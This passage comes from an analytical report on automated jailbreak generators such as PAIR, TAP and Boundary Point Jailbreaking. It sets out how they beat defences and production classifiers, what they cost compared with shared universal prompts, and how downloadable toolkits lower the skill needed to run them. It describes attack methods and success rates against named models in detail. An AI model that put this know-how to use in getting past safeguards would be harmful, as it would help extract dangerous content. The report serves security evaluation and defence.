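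### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Hagendorff and colleagues also tested a defence that added a fixed instruction to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had been escalating towards harm. With DeepSeek-R1 attacking, only five of 900 messages then produced a top-scoring reply. But the researchers didn't adapt the attacker's instructions to the defence, as a real attacker would.

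Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, show how much that omission can matter. They attacked 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, using a method chosen and tuned for each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Like PAIR, the automated methods all propose candidate prompts, score them and use the scores to propose better ones. In one, a language model rewrites the most promising candidates. In another, reinforcement learning also updates the attacker model.

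Only two of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten targeted prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of HarmBench against one jailbreak defence, RPO, which adds protective text to the model's prompt, and on 100% against the other, Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model. The researchers checked by hand that the attacks weren't just exploiting a weakness in the scoring.

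An automated procedure covered nearly all of a standard set of requests on two defended models. Nasr and colleagues gave it a generous budget because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it took. They also chose the attack they expected to work best on each defence, which takes expertise. Under the definition used here, their procedure is universal for expert users with a lot of computing power. It would take a further experiment to show that the same software works for someone who simply installs it.

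Human attackers can still outperform automated ones. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This result is in some tension with a forecast by Panfilov and colleagues that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. The forecast represents a human by a fixed test score of 89.8%, but, as the researchers note, people carry what they learn from one request to the next. A crowd of 500 also has the advantage that only one member needs to succeed.

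### Models behind production classifiers

None of these results comes from a model protected by the kind of classifiers that Anthropic uses for chemical and biological requests. Nasr and colleagues broke three of four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time, but in prompt-injection tests. Their search attack also received each detector's confidence score, which a user of a chat product would not see. Claude Sonnet 4, the most resistant of Hagendorff and colleagues' targets, had no such classifiers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested Sonnet 4 alongside newer models and lists only Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as having them. Sonnet 4's resistance probably came mostly from its refusal training.

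Researchers have run PAIR against simpler filters. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) tested PAIR and TAP against published filters placed around open-weight models. In *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026), PAIR attacked two weakly guarded models behind a detector that blocked suspicious exchanges. PAIR got harmful answers to five of 50 requests on each model, with up to 50 rounds of revision per request. One model was Vicuna, an old open-weight model that is notably easy to jailbreak without a filter. The 10% success rate on Vicuna suggests that even a fairly ordinary detector removes most of PAIR's coverage, at least when nobody tunes the attack to it.

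PAIR-style attacks have also worked on newer models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran PAIR, TAP and a third method on requests from 55 subcategories. In one published example, a PAIR attack got Opus 4.8 to describe how to exploit a software flaw, with the operational details withheld. Such an example shows that some requests get through, but not that the attack covers a whole domain. There appears to be no published evidence that PAIR or TAP can get most answers in a guarded chemical or biological domain from a model behind production classifiers.

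In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first fully automated method to produce universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, although it triggers many flags while it searches. Zhu and colleagues ran it against the deployed classifiers, and a single run produced 135 texts to place before a question. When they put a randomly chosen one in front of each of 25 harmful biology prompts, 92% to 100% of the resulting exchanges got past the classifier, depending on the model.

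Unlike PAIR, Boundary Point Jailbreaking finds universal prompts, which can be reused without further search. It shows that a program can get past production classifiers using only whether each message was flagged, but not that it can do so afresh for each request within a small number of messages, as a bespoke generator would need to.

### Forty questions

Even when measured coverage is high, an attacker may not get every answer they need. Suppose a project requires answers to 40 questions and a generator succeeds on 90% of them. That easily clears FAR.AI's threshold, but it leaves an average of four questions unanswered. If every question is equally hard and the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting all 40 answers is 0.9 to the power 40, or 1.5%. At 99% per question, the chance is 67%. For a 50% chance of getting all 40, the generator needs a success rate of about 98.3% on each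 question.

| Average success per question | Answers missing, on average | Chance of all 40 if questions are independent and equally hard | Lowest and highest possible chance without those assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 1.5% | 0% to 90% |
| 95% | 2 | 13% | 0% to 95% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% | 60% to 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.04 | 96% | 96% to 99.9% |

As the last column shows, an average of 90% doesn't determine how often the attacker gets a complete set. If the generator always succeeds on 36 questions and never on the other four, the average is 90% but the attacker never gets a complete set. If the generator works on the whole domain nine times out of ten and fails on all of it otherwise, the average is also 90%, but the attacker has a 90% chance of getting a complete set.

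If outcomes are independent, unequal difficulty always lowers the attacker's chance of succeeding on all 40 questions for a given average success rate. That chance is the product of the 40 separate chances, and a product of unequal numbers is smaller than the product of equal numbers with the same average. If the attacker has a 90% chance on every question, the chance of succeeding on all 40 is 1.5%. With 36 questions at 99% and four at 9%, the average is still 90%, but the chance of succeeding on all 40 falls to about one in 22,000.

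The available evidence suggests that some requests are harder to jailbreak than others. Results varied widely by request for both AmpleGCG and the entrants in Anthropic's bounty programme. Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers were over three times as likely to get a top-scoring reply on cybercrime as on drugs.

The hardest requests are likely to be the ones that matter most, because developers guard the most dangerous requests most heavily. Benchmarks such as HarmBench mix these with many others, so a generator can score well even if it fails on every request that the safeguards exist to block.

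There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the 40-question sum. First, some of the difficulty comes from the target model rather than the question. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* compares the same requests across three models and treats a request that succeeds on only one of them as a weakness of that model. An attacker who fails on one model can try the question on another. More importantly, few projects need every answer to come from a jailbroken model, because textbooks, search engines and unguarded models can supply some of them. Four missing answers may stop a project, but only if they are hard to find elsewhere. A tester would learn more from the success rate on questions with no easy alternative source than from the average over all 40.

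### What the judge can tell

So far, an answer has counted as a success when a judge accepted it. PAIR stops once its judge accepts an answer, so if the judge wrongly accepts a useless one, PAIR returns it as a success.

*Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* measured how often automated attacks claim false successes. In the test with a blocking detector, PAIR claimed eight successes on one model and 12 on the other, but a final check confirmed only five on each. The researchers then changed the defence to answer suspicious exchanges with a controlled, harmless reply that looked like a success, instead of blocking them. PAIR claimed 43 and 47 successes out of 50, and the final check confirmed none.

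Stronger judges make fewer mistakes, but they mainly help the program choose its single best prompt. When Panfilov and colleagues changed the judge and kept the attacker the same, the number of requests with at least one harmful reply among the 25 tries hardly changed, because the judge had little effect on the quality of the prompts that the attacker wrote. The researchers conclude that an expensive judge is unnecessary during the attack, since someone can pick out the good replies afterwards. That is good advice for a red team with a reliable way to check answers. A novice with 25 replies to a chemistry question can't check them reliably, so the lower success rate, for the one prompt the judge ranks first, is a better estimate of how often the attack would work for a novice.

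Judges also use different criteria. Sharma and colleagues gave their automated grader a list of topics that a good answer should contain. The grader checked how many of these an answer covered, whether the relevant terms appeared in the right context and whether the answer offered concrete steps. This is much more demanding than checking whether the target refused, but an answer could mention every topic on the list and still get a quantity or temperature wrong.

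Hagendorff and colleagues also say that they could not confirm the accuracy of the answers or rule out invented content. Their three judges agreed moderately well on exact scores (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance), and the judges' average closely matched the researchers' own scores on 100 replies. But this agreement shows only that the answers looked equally convincing to the judges and the researchers.

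A more capable judge could check the substance of the answers, but to reliably spot errors in an answer about nerve agents, it needs substantial knowledge of nerve agents. If the judge is an unguarded model, the attacker could ask it many of the questions directly. Checking is usually easier than answering, so the judge may still be useful, but the jailbreak adds less as the judge becomes more reliable.

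### How much accuracy a jailbreak costs

A direct way to test the answers is to ask questions with known solutions and compare a jailbroken model's answers with the same model's normal answers. In 2024 Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT, a scoring method that rates how specific and convincing an answer is. Many published attacks produced answers that complied in form but were worse than the model's answers to ordinary requests. In 2025 Nikolić and colleagues named this loss the jailbreak tax and defined it as the relative drop in usefulness compared with a version of the model that doesn't refuse. They tested eight attacks on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using mathematics and biology questions. Fine-tuning a model to comply reduced its usefulness by almost nothing, while PAIR and TAP reduced it by more than 90% in the worst cases. At a tax of 90%, a model that would normally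 get 80 of 100 questions right gets eight.

An attack that succeeds on every request is of little use if nine in ten of the good answers disappear, so that finding alone would nearly rule out PAIR and TAP as universal jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues' own experiment, from May 2026, complicates that conclusion. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, and 19 of the 28 disguised the text with a cipher. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, to imitate an attacker trying to get the most from the model.

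The loss of accuracy shrank as the models improved. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to the maximum, lost 7.7%. Much of the difference came from the ciphers, because the stronger models could decode text that Haiku could not. With jailbreaks that don't use ciphers, the loss was in single digits from Sonnet 4 upwards, and Opus 4.6 lost 2% under Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on jailbreaks reducing accuracy when they argue that a model is safe. The finding is easier to trust because it is inconvenient for Anthropic, but the study covers only Anthropic's models and uses harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones.

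The two sets of results differ in both the models and the attacks:

| Attack | Target | Share of normal accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR and TAP, Nikolić and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Up to more than 90% |
| Fine-tuning, Nikolić and colleagues | The same study | Near zero |
| Average of 28 jailbreaks, Zhu and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% |
| Average of 28 jailbreaks, Zhu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 7.7% |
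| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Zhu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 2% |
| PAIR and TAP | Frontier models of 2026 | No published measurement found |

Model strength explains part of the gap, since a disguised request takes extra work to answer and a stronger model has more ability to spare. The type of attack probably explains much of the rest. The attacks that degrade answers least leave the question's wording unchanged. Boundary Point Jailbreaking puts text before the question, and GCG suffixes, which barely degrade answers on any of the Claude models, go after it. A cipher changes how the question looks but keeps all its content, so a model that can decode it loses little accuracy. PAIR and TAP have an attacker model rewrite the request, which may slightly change what it asks for. If the rewrite omits a detail that the answer depends on, even a perfect target can't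 recover it.

If this explanation is right, better targets won't remove the loss from PAIR and TAP as they did for ciphers, but better attacker models might. The loss could also be small, because PAIR often surrounds a request with a fictional or professional setting, and Zhu and colleagues found that role-play of this general kind reduces strong models' performance only slightly. The size of the loss depends on how often the attacker model changes the question itself rather than just the setting. We can't learn this from the study's results, because none of its 28 jailbreaks needed a language model to write it.

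Small losses in accuracy also compound over a long project. If a jailbreak reduces the chance of a correct answer by 7.7% on each of 40 questions, and errors are independent, the chance of getting all 40 right falls to about 4% of what it would be without the jailbreak (0.923 to the power 40). With a 2% loss, it falls to about 45%. An attacker can recover some of this by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers, which works when the errors are random but fails when the model repeats the same mistake.

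Jailbreaks reduce performance more on harder tasks. Across all models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the most reasoning-heavy set of questions and by 12.0% on the set that relied most on recall. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carried out a multi-step task as an agent, and a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. A novice who asks a jailbroken frontier model for a fact will probably get the right one, but can rely on it less to plan or troubleshoot a long procedure.

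The missing experiment would test PAIR and TAP on a frontier model that refuses a set of harmless questions with known answers. For each question, researchers could then report whether the generator got an answer, whether the answer was correct, and whether the judge could tell if it was correct.

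## What a generator costs compared with a shared prompt

PAIR and TAP send many messages for each answer, while someone with a working universal prompt sends one. But somebody has to find that prompt first, and on a well-defended model the search can be long. Which approach takes less effort overall depends mainly on how many answers the attacker wants.

### The break-even point

Suppose a shared prompt costs F to develop, and each message to the target model costs c. Getting n answers then costs F + cn. A generator costs G to set up and sends k messages per request, so n answers cost G + kcn. The two totals are equal when

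n* = (F − G) / ((k − 1)c)

The numerator is the resources the generator saves at the start compared with the shared prompt, and the denominator is the extra resources it uses on each request. The generator uses fewer resources in total only for projects with fewer than n* requests.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a shared prompt costs F = $1,000 to develop, a generator costs G = $100 to set up, each query costs c = $0.05, and the generator needs k = 30 queries per request. The generator saves $900 at the start but costs an extra 29 × $0.05 = $1.45 per request, so the break-even point is about 620 requests. For 40 requests, the generator would cost $160 and the prompt $1,002. For 5,000 requests, the generator would cost $7,600 and the prompt $1,250.

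Only the person who develops a shared prompt pays its development cost, F. Once that person posts the prompt, a generator costs everyone else more from the first request onwards. A generator therefore saves money only when no working public prompt exists, or when prompts stop working faster than people can replace them.

Patches are the usual reason that prompts stop working. Suppose the developer blocks the shared prompt P times during the project, and the attacker spends R on a replacement each time. The break-even point becomes

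n* = (F + PR − G) / ((k − 1)c)

If the attacker has to start from scratch after each patch (R = $1,000), the first patch moves the break-even point from about 620 requests to 1,310, and each further patch adds 690. If the attacker can adapt the old prompt for $300, each patch adds only 207 requests. In that case, the shared prompt never breaks even if patches arrive more often than once every 207 requests.

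This assumes the generator still works after each patch without changes. If it also needs repair, R should be the cost of repairing the prompt minus the cost of repairing the generator. If the two cost the same to repair, patches give the generator no advantage.

### Attacker-model fees, labour and bans

The simple cost model leaves out the fee for the attacker model. *The Trojan Example* (2025) estimates the fees for both the target and attacker models in an attack on GPT-4o that uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker. Each round costs about $0.0036 for the message to the target and $0.0001 for the rewriting, so five rounds cost just under two cents. The paper calls this the cost per jailbreak, but it is the cost of five rounds, whether or not they succeed.

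At these prices, the attacker model adds only about 3% to the bill. The low price of messages matters much more. With c at $0.0036 and the other invented figures unchanged, the break-even point rises from 620 requests to about 8,600, because cheap messages shrink the generator's only disadvantage. A more expensive target model lowers the break-even point, and so does a reasoning model that writes long plans before each attempt.

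Labour probably matters more than either fee. At $200 an hour, the five hours the UK AI Security Institute's team spent on one model's best-guarded category would cost $1,000, which happens to equal the invented F. The 1,700 hours of unsuccessful red-teaming on Anthropic's improved classifiers would cost $340,000.

Generators need labour too. Hagendorff and colleagues tested their attacker's instructions extensively before the main experiment, and that effort belongs in G. Each request also takes labour if someone has to pick the useful reply out of several. At two minutes per request and $30 an hour, this adds $1 to each request and lowers the break-even point from 620 to about 370.

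The model also ignores bans, which threaten the generator more because it would send 18,600 messages over those 620 requests, most of them failures.

### What it costs to find a universal prompt

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, published in July 2026, offers some of the best public evidence on F for recent models. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million valid ways. They tested 1,000 combinations that the software drew at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer assembled from blocks that tend to work. The attacks in both pools were spread roughly evenly over the 23 blocks that can carry a harmful request on their own, so the red-teamer could not just refine one favourite.

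Running every combination on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so the researchers used three rounds. In the first, they tested each combination on eight requests from each of the five domains. A combination advanced in a domain if it worked on at least four. They then tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests per domain, again with a 50% threshold. The last round used all 72 requests in the domain and applied FAR.AI's 75% threshold.

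| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-guided candidates | Average spending per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found (estimated above $14,200) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found (estimated above $14,200) |

The counts understate the value of expertise because the expert's pool of candidates was half the size of the random one. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. Both methods did well and badly on much the same models and domains, so Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert improved attacks on known weaknesses but did not uncover new kinds.

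None of the four models had a universal jailbreak in biology. Claude Fable 5 blocked every unmodified request in all five domains. The providers of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked most unmodified biology requests before the model began to answer, but none about explosives. Filters probably explain some of the difference between domains, but they can't explain all of the difference between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters stopped few explosives requests, yet the toolkit found no universal jailbreak for explosives on that model.

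### How FAR.AI estimated the cost

The $58 and $278 figures are the total spending on each model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. They imply total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average cost is a fair measure of how common the weaknesses are, but an attacker needs only one jailbreak and can't spread the cost over the 63 found on Grok 4.5.

Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what one attacker would spend in a single domain before finding one universal jailbreak. Their imagined attacker takes candidates in random order, tries each on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than four. The attacker tests the survivors on up to 103 requests and stops at the first that passes. That many requests are enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from one of 75%, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a candidate at the threshold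 and an 80% chance of accepting a good one. The expected cost is roughly

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

with an upward correction when the successful candidates are near-copies of each other.

By this measure, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out biology. An attacker who skips the first test and runs all 103 requests on every candidate would pay $719 to $954 on Grok 4.5 and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of that money is spent proving that a prompt is universal, so a real attacker might spend less by trying a promising prompt on just the questions they want answered.

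Grok 4.5's weakest domain depends on whether one measures the average cost of a jailbreak or the cost of getting just one. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the average cost in cyber, the lowest of any domain. But for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which the search succeeded, at $206. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on the same idea. The announcement also says the $58 attack extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested", which overstates the result. According to the full report, most of the universal jailbreaks from random search passed in only one domain, and none passed in biology.

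The $14,200 bound for the other two models comes from a statistical rule of thumb. If none of N independent attempts succeeds, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/N. FAR.AI therefore calculated the expected cost as if three candidates had passed instead of none. The result is a lower bound on average spending, so a lucky attacker could pay less. The bound mostly reflects how extensively FAR.AI searched, and it is the same for all 12 combinations of model and domain with no universal jailbreak, including biology on Grok 4.5, so it can't show which of them is hardest to break.

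All of these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they exclude the time spent building it. FAR.AI describes them as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not as a market price.

### Why these are not prices for PAIR or TAP

FAR.AI left out methods that adapt to the target's replies, so its results don't measure the cost of PAIR or TAP. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, which accompanies an interview with him. Timm and colleagues say that searching against a live model is affordable for a handful of prompts but too expensive across many variants and hundreds of requests. That limit is sensible for a tester who has to cover four models and five domains, but an attacker with 40 questions has only a handful of prompts to produce.

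In terms of the cost model, FAR.AI estimated the part of F that goes on messages, and left k unmeasured. Its estimates can still replace the invented F, with G at $100, c at $0.05 and k at 30 as before:

| Cost of developing the shared prompt | Basis | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| $164 | Grok 4.5, median of five domains | 44 requests |
| $393 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, median of five domains | About 200 requests |
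| $1,000 | Invented example | About 620 requests |
| $14,200 | Lower bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | At least 9,700 requests |

Against a weakly guarded model, a shared prompt is so easy to find that a generator saves little even on a 40-question project. The generator looks far better against a strongly guarded model, but the last row assumes that it still needs only 30 messages per request. If it needed 3,000, the break-even point would fall to about 94 requests. The generator might also fail completely. There appears to be no published value of k for PAIR or TAP on the domains that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol guard most heavily.

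The missing number can't be inferred from FAR.AI's ranking, because models that resist fixed attacks don't always resist adaptive ones. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the technology company Cisco tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with conversations that adapt to the model's refusals. With adaptive conversations, the attack success rate rose from the low single digits to nearly 25% against GPT-5.4, and from about 18% to 73% against Gemini 3 Pro. By contrast, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was relatively vulnerable to single prompts but had the lowest rate of all under adaptive attack, at about 8%. A developer whose model is expensive to break with fixed prompts therefore still has to test it against a generator.

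### Comparing attacks at equal budgets

Published success rates often aren't enough to compare a generator with a shared prompt, because researchers allow different numbers of messages for different attacks. An attack that succeeds on 90% of requests with 100 messages each may be worse than one that succeeds on 70% with five.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, tested 11 published attacks on five models, allowing each attack up to 100 messages to the target per request. They counted every refused or blocked message and stopped at the first success. They compared attacks by messages to the target because every attack has to send them, anyone can count them, and repeated suspicious messages can get an attacker rate-limited or banned. They recorded calls to the attacker model separately.

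The ranking of the methods changed with the number of messages allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five messages, compared with 43.5% for a method that makes random changes to a prompt and tries again. Within 100 messages, the random method succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. PAIR ranked last of eight methods at one message, when it had no replies to use. It ranked third at five messages and sixth at 100.

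These tests give real values for k. Averaged over the five models, PAIR used 47.8 messages per request and TAP 40.3, including requests where they failed. With the other invented figures unchanged, the break-even points are about 385 requests for PAIR and 460 for TAP.

Failures also raise the price of each answer. *TRACE* (2026) defines the expected cost per successful jailbreak as the average budget spent per request divided by the success rate. Applied to He and colleagues' results, the formula gives:

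| Attack | Average success rate | Messages per request | Messages per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 60.8% | 47.8 | 79 |
| TAP | 70.3% | 40.3 | 57 |
| Random changes | 81.3% | 42.5 | 52 |
| A set of eight fixed templates | 90.7% | At most 8 | At most 9 |

The averages combine very different results across targets. TAP needed about 12 messages per success on Llama 3.1 70B and about 380 on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The formula also counts all answers equally, which suits someone who wants as many harmful answers as possible but not someone who needs 40 particular ones.

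Eight fixed templates beat both generators on these models at a fraction of the price. Against newer closed models, the templates did much worse. Within 20 messages per request, TAP succeeded on 50% of requests to GPT-5 and 43% to Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the templates succeeded on 33% and 11%. The rates were almost equal on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 12% for TAP and 11% for the templates. FAR.AI broke that model and one other cheaply, although with different attacks and different requests. He and colleagues used a small attacker model with seven billion parameters, so a stronger one might raise TAP's success rates. In the 100-message tests, they judged success with a harmful-content classifier that can't check accuracy, so a usable answer probably costs more than these figures suggest.

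### Counting computation as well as messages

Two attacks that send the same number of messages can require different amounts of computation. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should measure an attack by the computation it needs, as cryptographers measure a cipher by the computation needed to break it. They count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a model performs. Processing a text takes roughly 2 × N × L of them, where N is the number of parameters in the model and L is the length of the text in tokens. The total for PAIR includes the operations of both the attacker model and the target. GCG needs much more computation per step because it tests 128 candidate suffixes before it requests a single reply.

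On Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, PAIR reached a success rate of 97% in ten steps and a set of templates reached 94%. But to succeed on half of the requests, PAIR needed about 1.7 times as much computation as the templates, and GCG needed about 17 times as much. As the Qwen2.5 models grew from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, the computation needed rose twentyfold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for the templates. Larger models take more computation to run, so part of any increase does not reflect stronger resistance.

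These ratios are safer to use than the absolute totals, which appear to leave out the judge. By the paper's formula, running its eight-billion-parameter judge once would take more computation than many of the reported totals. The omission matters for PAIR, which can't run without a judge. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only small open-weight models, with at most ten steps.

He and colleagues object that nobody outside the company can calculate how much computation a closed model uses, and that a single total treats different resources as interchangeable. The objection is strongest for a generator. An attacker can run an open-weight attacker model on a private computer without the target's developer seeing anything, but every message to the target leaves a record. The number of messages is therefore a better measure of the risk of detection than computation, though computation is the better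 measure of the money spent.

Some researchers adjust the success rate for the number of steps an attack takes. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives a success on the first attempt a score of 1 and lowers the score by an amount that grows with the square of the number of further steps. With the setting used in the paper, a success at the end of the budget still scores 0.8. An attack that succeeds on every request with its last permitted step therefore gets the same score as one that succeeds on 80% of requests at the first attempt, even though it takes more steps and succeeds on more requests. A curve that shows the success rate at each budget distinguishes the two.

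Even a full curve for messages to the target does not show that a generator can send fewer of them by making more calls to its attacker model. To succeed on 60% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR needed a limit of 13 messages to the target and made about seven calls to its attacker model per request. Another generator in He and colleagues' comparison reached the same success rate with a single message to the target, after about 17 calls to the attacker model. At the fees that *The Trojan Example* estimates, those 17 calls cost less than one message to GPT-4o. An attacker who can do most of the work in private therefore pays little more and gives the developer far fewer failed attempts to notice.

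## Can a generator be shared, and does it survive a patch?

In the cost comparison, the attacker already had a working generator. Anyone can copy and paste a universal prompt, but it stops working once the developer blocks it. A generator is as serious a threat only if it reaches people who couldn't build one, and it would be a worse threat if it also kept working after the developer responded.

### Software that anyone can download

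Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) published the TAP program along with their paper, *Tree of Attacks*. It runs for up to ten rounds. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every prompt it is working on, and the judge discards those that have drifted from the original request. The program sends the rest to the target, and the judge scores the replies from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search. Otherwise the program keeps the ten best prompts and starts the next round. PAIR is the special case that writes one variation at a time and discards nothing, and TAP needs only a few more lines of code than PAIR.

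Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that their work could help people extract harmful content with fewer resources, but they argue that open research draws attention and money to safeguards. To limit the harm, they told the affected companies and released only a handful of the prompts that had worked. They add that using the code takes "a degree of technical knowledge", though earlier in the paper they warn that automated attacks "can be utilized by anyone without an understanding of LLMs". Both statements can be true, since running a program may take some technical knowledge but no understanding of how language models work.

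Withholding the prompts protected models less than withholding the program would have. Of 45 prompts that the program, TAP, found for GPT-4, 29 also worked on GPT-4 Turbo, but only five worked on Claude 3 Opus. When the researchers ran TAP itself against Claude 3 Opus, it succeeded on 60% of requests, with an average of 116 messages per request.

Security testers have since built the method into general toolkits for people checking their own products. The documentation for garak, an open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models, lists both TAP and PAIR, but its developers have marked the live versions of both as inactive. A third version, which replays prompts from earlier TAP runs, is marked active. Someone who runs only that version has a fixed list of old prompts rather than a generator.

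PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for testing AI systems, includes TAP among its ready-made attacks, according to Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks*. The testing company Promptfoo offers a similar loop, which its *Iterative Jailbreaks Strategy* credits partly to TAP. The loop makes four rounds of revision by default. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* recommends adaptive attacks by default because they succeed more often than fixed ones, but warns that they need many calls to both the attacker model and the target.

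With PyRIT and Promptfoo, the user writes some code or edits a settings file. Other tools need less setup. Gupta (2026), in *Jailbreaker*, describes a program from the security company SpecterOps with a graphical interface. The user selects the target, attacker and judge models, picks PAIR, TAP or another attack, and starts the run. Gupta recommends PyRIT for people who want to assemble their own tests, and Jailbreaker for those who want to avoid writing code for each one. With the agent in Dreadnode's *Run your first AI red-teaming campaign*, the user types one sentence giving the target, goal, attack type and number of rounds, and the agent sets up and runs the attack.

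The barrier of technical knowledge that Mehrotra and colleagues relied on in 2023 is therefore lower. A user of these last two tools needs to know only how to install a program and open an account with a model provider.

### What the software leaves out

A toolkit doesn't come with an attacker model that will write attacks without refusing. According to Microsoft's documentation, the attacker model works best without content moderation, because a moderated one may refuse to write the attack. Retraining an attacker model not to refuse, as Panfilov and colleagues did, takes skill, but a user can download one that someone else has already retrained.

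The attacker model also has to be capable enough. garak's default attacker has eight billion parameters, which is reasonable for a routine check of a small product. Against a leading model, it would be at a serious disadvantage because it is much less capable than its target.

The user also needs access to the target. A downloaded program sends its messages from the user's own account, and every user who runs it makes a new set of failed attempts. When someone shares a universal prompt, only the person who found it has to make those failed attempts.

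Finally, the user needs a judge that can tell a successful jailbreak from a failed one. According to garak's documentation, the judge "needs to be particularly good" for the attack to work. Mehrotra and colleagues found that their judge, GPT-4, missed no real jailbreaks but wrongly accepted 13% of the failures. If these errors were independent, a search with 20 failed attempts would have a 94% chance of stopping at a false success. The true figure for a well-guarded target is probably much lower, because most of the replies would be plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

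In an example from its documentation, Microsoft ran a two-turn attack to get step-by-step instructions for picking a lock. The automatic scorer gave the result full marks and described it as detailed instructions, but much of the text is a survey of lock-picking history and types of tool. A hobbyist would notice the difference, but a novice asking about chemistry might not notice if the answer had the same flaw.

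### Written instructions in place of code

A capable reasoning model makes most of the special software unnecessary when it acts as the attacker. In Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment, the program connecting the attacker to the target mainly had to pass messages between them.

The attack in that experiment depended on the written instructions, so an attacker with a reasoning model needs good instructions rather than the good program an older model required. Instructions are at least as easy to share as a program. They are also easier for developers to use, because a developer who obtains them can run the same attack in an afternoon and collect the resulting prompts.

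Hagendorff and colleagues withheld these texts, but Mehrotra and colleagues printed the instructions for TAP's attacker model in their paper, which makes the handful of prompts they held back seem even less important. A reasoning model can write a more persuasive message, but it doesn't solve the problems of access and judging, because the message still goes out from the user's account and the user still has to decide whether to trust the reply.

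### What withholding achieves

Unlike TAP's creators, the UK AI Security Institute withheld its code, the attack strings and some details of the algorithm to reduce the risk of the method spreading, according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, its post accompanying the paper by Davies and colleagues. Before publishing, it told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack, which had beaten both companies' classifiers.

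The institute's researchers spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with their help. If "several weeks" means four, reproducing it would cost about $32,000 in labour at the $200 an hour assumed earlier. That is nearly 100 times the cost of the messages for the institute's attack on Anthropic's classifiers, which was about $330.

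The company researcher had help, so some of the delay probably came from the difficulty of building and tuning the program rather than from secrecy. That difficulty protects better than secrecy, which a single leak would end. But this is the experience of one researcher, and the attack would become easier for everyone if someone published a working copy. For example, people who have never read the TAP paper can now run its attack from a menu.

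Withholding the program is also not enough for a method like Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because its output is a universal prompt. One skilled person can run the program and give the prompt to novices, who don't need an attacker model or a judge. With PAIR or TAP, a novice needs the program, or someone willing to run it, for each new question.

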